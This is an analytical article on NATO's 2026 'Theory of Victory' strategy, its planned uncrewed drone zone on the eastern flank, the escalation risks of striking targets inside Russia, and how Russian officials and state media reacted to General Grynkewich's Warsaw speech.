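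NATO says its measures are defensive. Col. Martin O'Donnell, Grynkewich's spokesman, stressed the alliance's "purely defensive" nature and the need to avoid "unintended provocations", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO drafts ‘Theory of Victory’ to defeat possible Russian attack* (2026). This is a credible account of NATO's intentions, partly because 32 governments would struggle to agree on a surprise attack, let alone keep it secret. But Russian officers will plan for what the weapons can do. NATO could make its assurance more useful by publicly committing to keep the uncrewed zone on allied territory unless Russia attacks. It would give up little by doing so if it already intends to follow this rule.

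### The "Theory of Victory"

The EFDI belongs to the opening stage of the "Theory of Victory", the strategy that Bloomberg reported on 5 October 2026. After blocking an incursion, NATO would destroy the enemy's command systems to win "quickly and overwhelmingly", according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, had recently said there was no sign that Russia was preparing a conventional attack, but that Europe should expect more hybrid attacks, which include sabotage and cyberattacks.

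General Grynkewich presented the strategy on 12 October at the Warsaw Security Forum. Großwald's *SACEUR Grynkewich Sets Out NATO's Theory of Victory in Warsaw* (2026) summarises its stages as blocking the attack, blunting the advance and breaking the "warfighting system behind it". He also said NATO was ready to fight "tonight", according to Euronews' *Grynkewich przedstawił trzy elementy strategii NATO wobec Rosji* (2026). But Duyvesteyn's *A Theory of Victory?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We are not seeking to impose a strategic defeat on our adversary." NATO wanted to defeat the forces attacking it, "but no more".

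Świerczyński (2026), in *Grynkewich w Warszawie i jego „teoria zwycięstwa” z Rosją*, reported that some listeners were disappointed that the general had outlined a firm but limited response and not a plan to crush Russia. Duyvesteyn, a Dutch scholar of strategy, objects that NATO doesn't have enough of the forces it would need. She also finds no explanation of how stopping an attack would lead to a political settlement, or of what would make Russia give up. These are fair criticisms of a theory of how to win a war, but the limited aim probably helps to prevent one, because a Russian government that doesn't fear for its survival has less reason to escalate.

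In practice, however, Moscow may find it hard to see that NATO's aim is limited. To break the system behind an attack, NATO would presumably have to strike headquarters and communications inside Russia. Some of these could also serve Russia's nuclear forces, and Moscow might take their loss as the start of a larger campaign. The New Voice of Ukraine reported that on 1 October Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons in a military conflict with NATO. He may have been bluffing, but NATO would need to choose targets that kept its limited aim believable.

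### Russian reactions

Russian officials and state media have reacted with accusations and ridicule. *El plan que teje la OTAN sobre drones en plena histeria antirrusa* (2026), published by the state broadcaster RT en Español on 14 August, presented the drone network as part of an anti-Russian campaign. It cited Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov's earlier statement that Western leaders were "seriously" preparing for war and still wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia. But it also said that people would choose the targets and that tanks, aircraft and artillery would remain the backbone of NATO's forces. In October, Vesti.ru repeated NATO's description of its measures as defensive. It also repeated the Kremlin's usual denial of aggressive plans and its claim that Russian exercises respond to a growing threat from the alliance.

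The reaction to the Warsaw speech was sharper. Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, dismissed it as "a madhouse on tour", according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The same article reported that Grynkewich did not expect an attack and did not seek Russia's strategic defeat, so his assurances reached Russian readers. The state-run translation site InoSMI ran an article from The Guardian under a headline about a NATO "threat" to destroy "everything and everyone", and mentioned only in the summary below that this would happen if Russia acted against the alliance. The privately owned newspaper Kommersant described the strategy more neutrally, as a three-stage plan for repelling an attack with conventional weapons.

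In a Rossiyskaya Gazeta commentary, Ivan Sysoev called the speech an advertisement meant to make Europeans spend more on American technology. This has some basis, since Bloomberg had also reported that the strategy was supposed to encourage defence investment. Sysoev then suggested, without evidence, that NATO's generals have plans for preventive strikes on Russia that they can't show in public.

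The state agency RIA Novosti reported on 16 October that Grynkewich had described the strategy as a clear signal to Russia. The public replies don't reveal how the Russian government understood the signal, since a government that took the EFDI seriously would still have good reason to mock it. Changes in Russia's forces would reveal more. If its army moved depots farther from the Estonian border or began practising attacks through dense swarms of drones, that would suggest its generals expect the system to work, but not that they have ruled out an attack.
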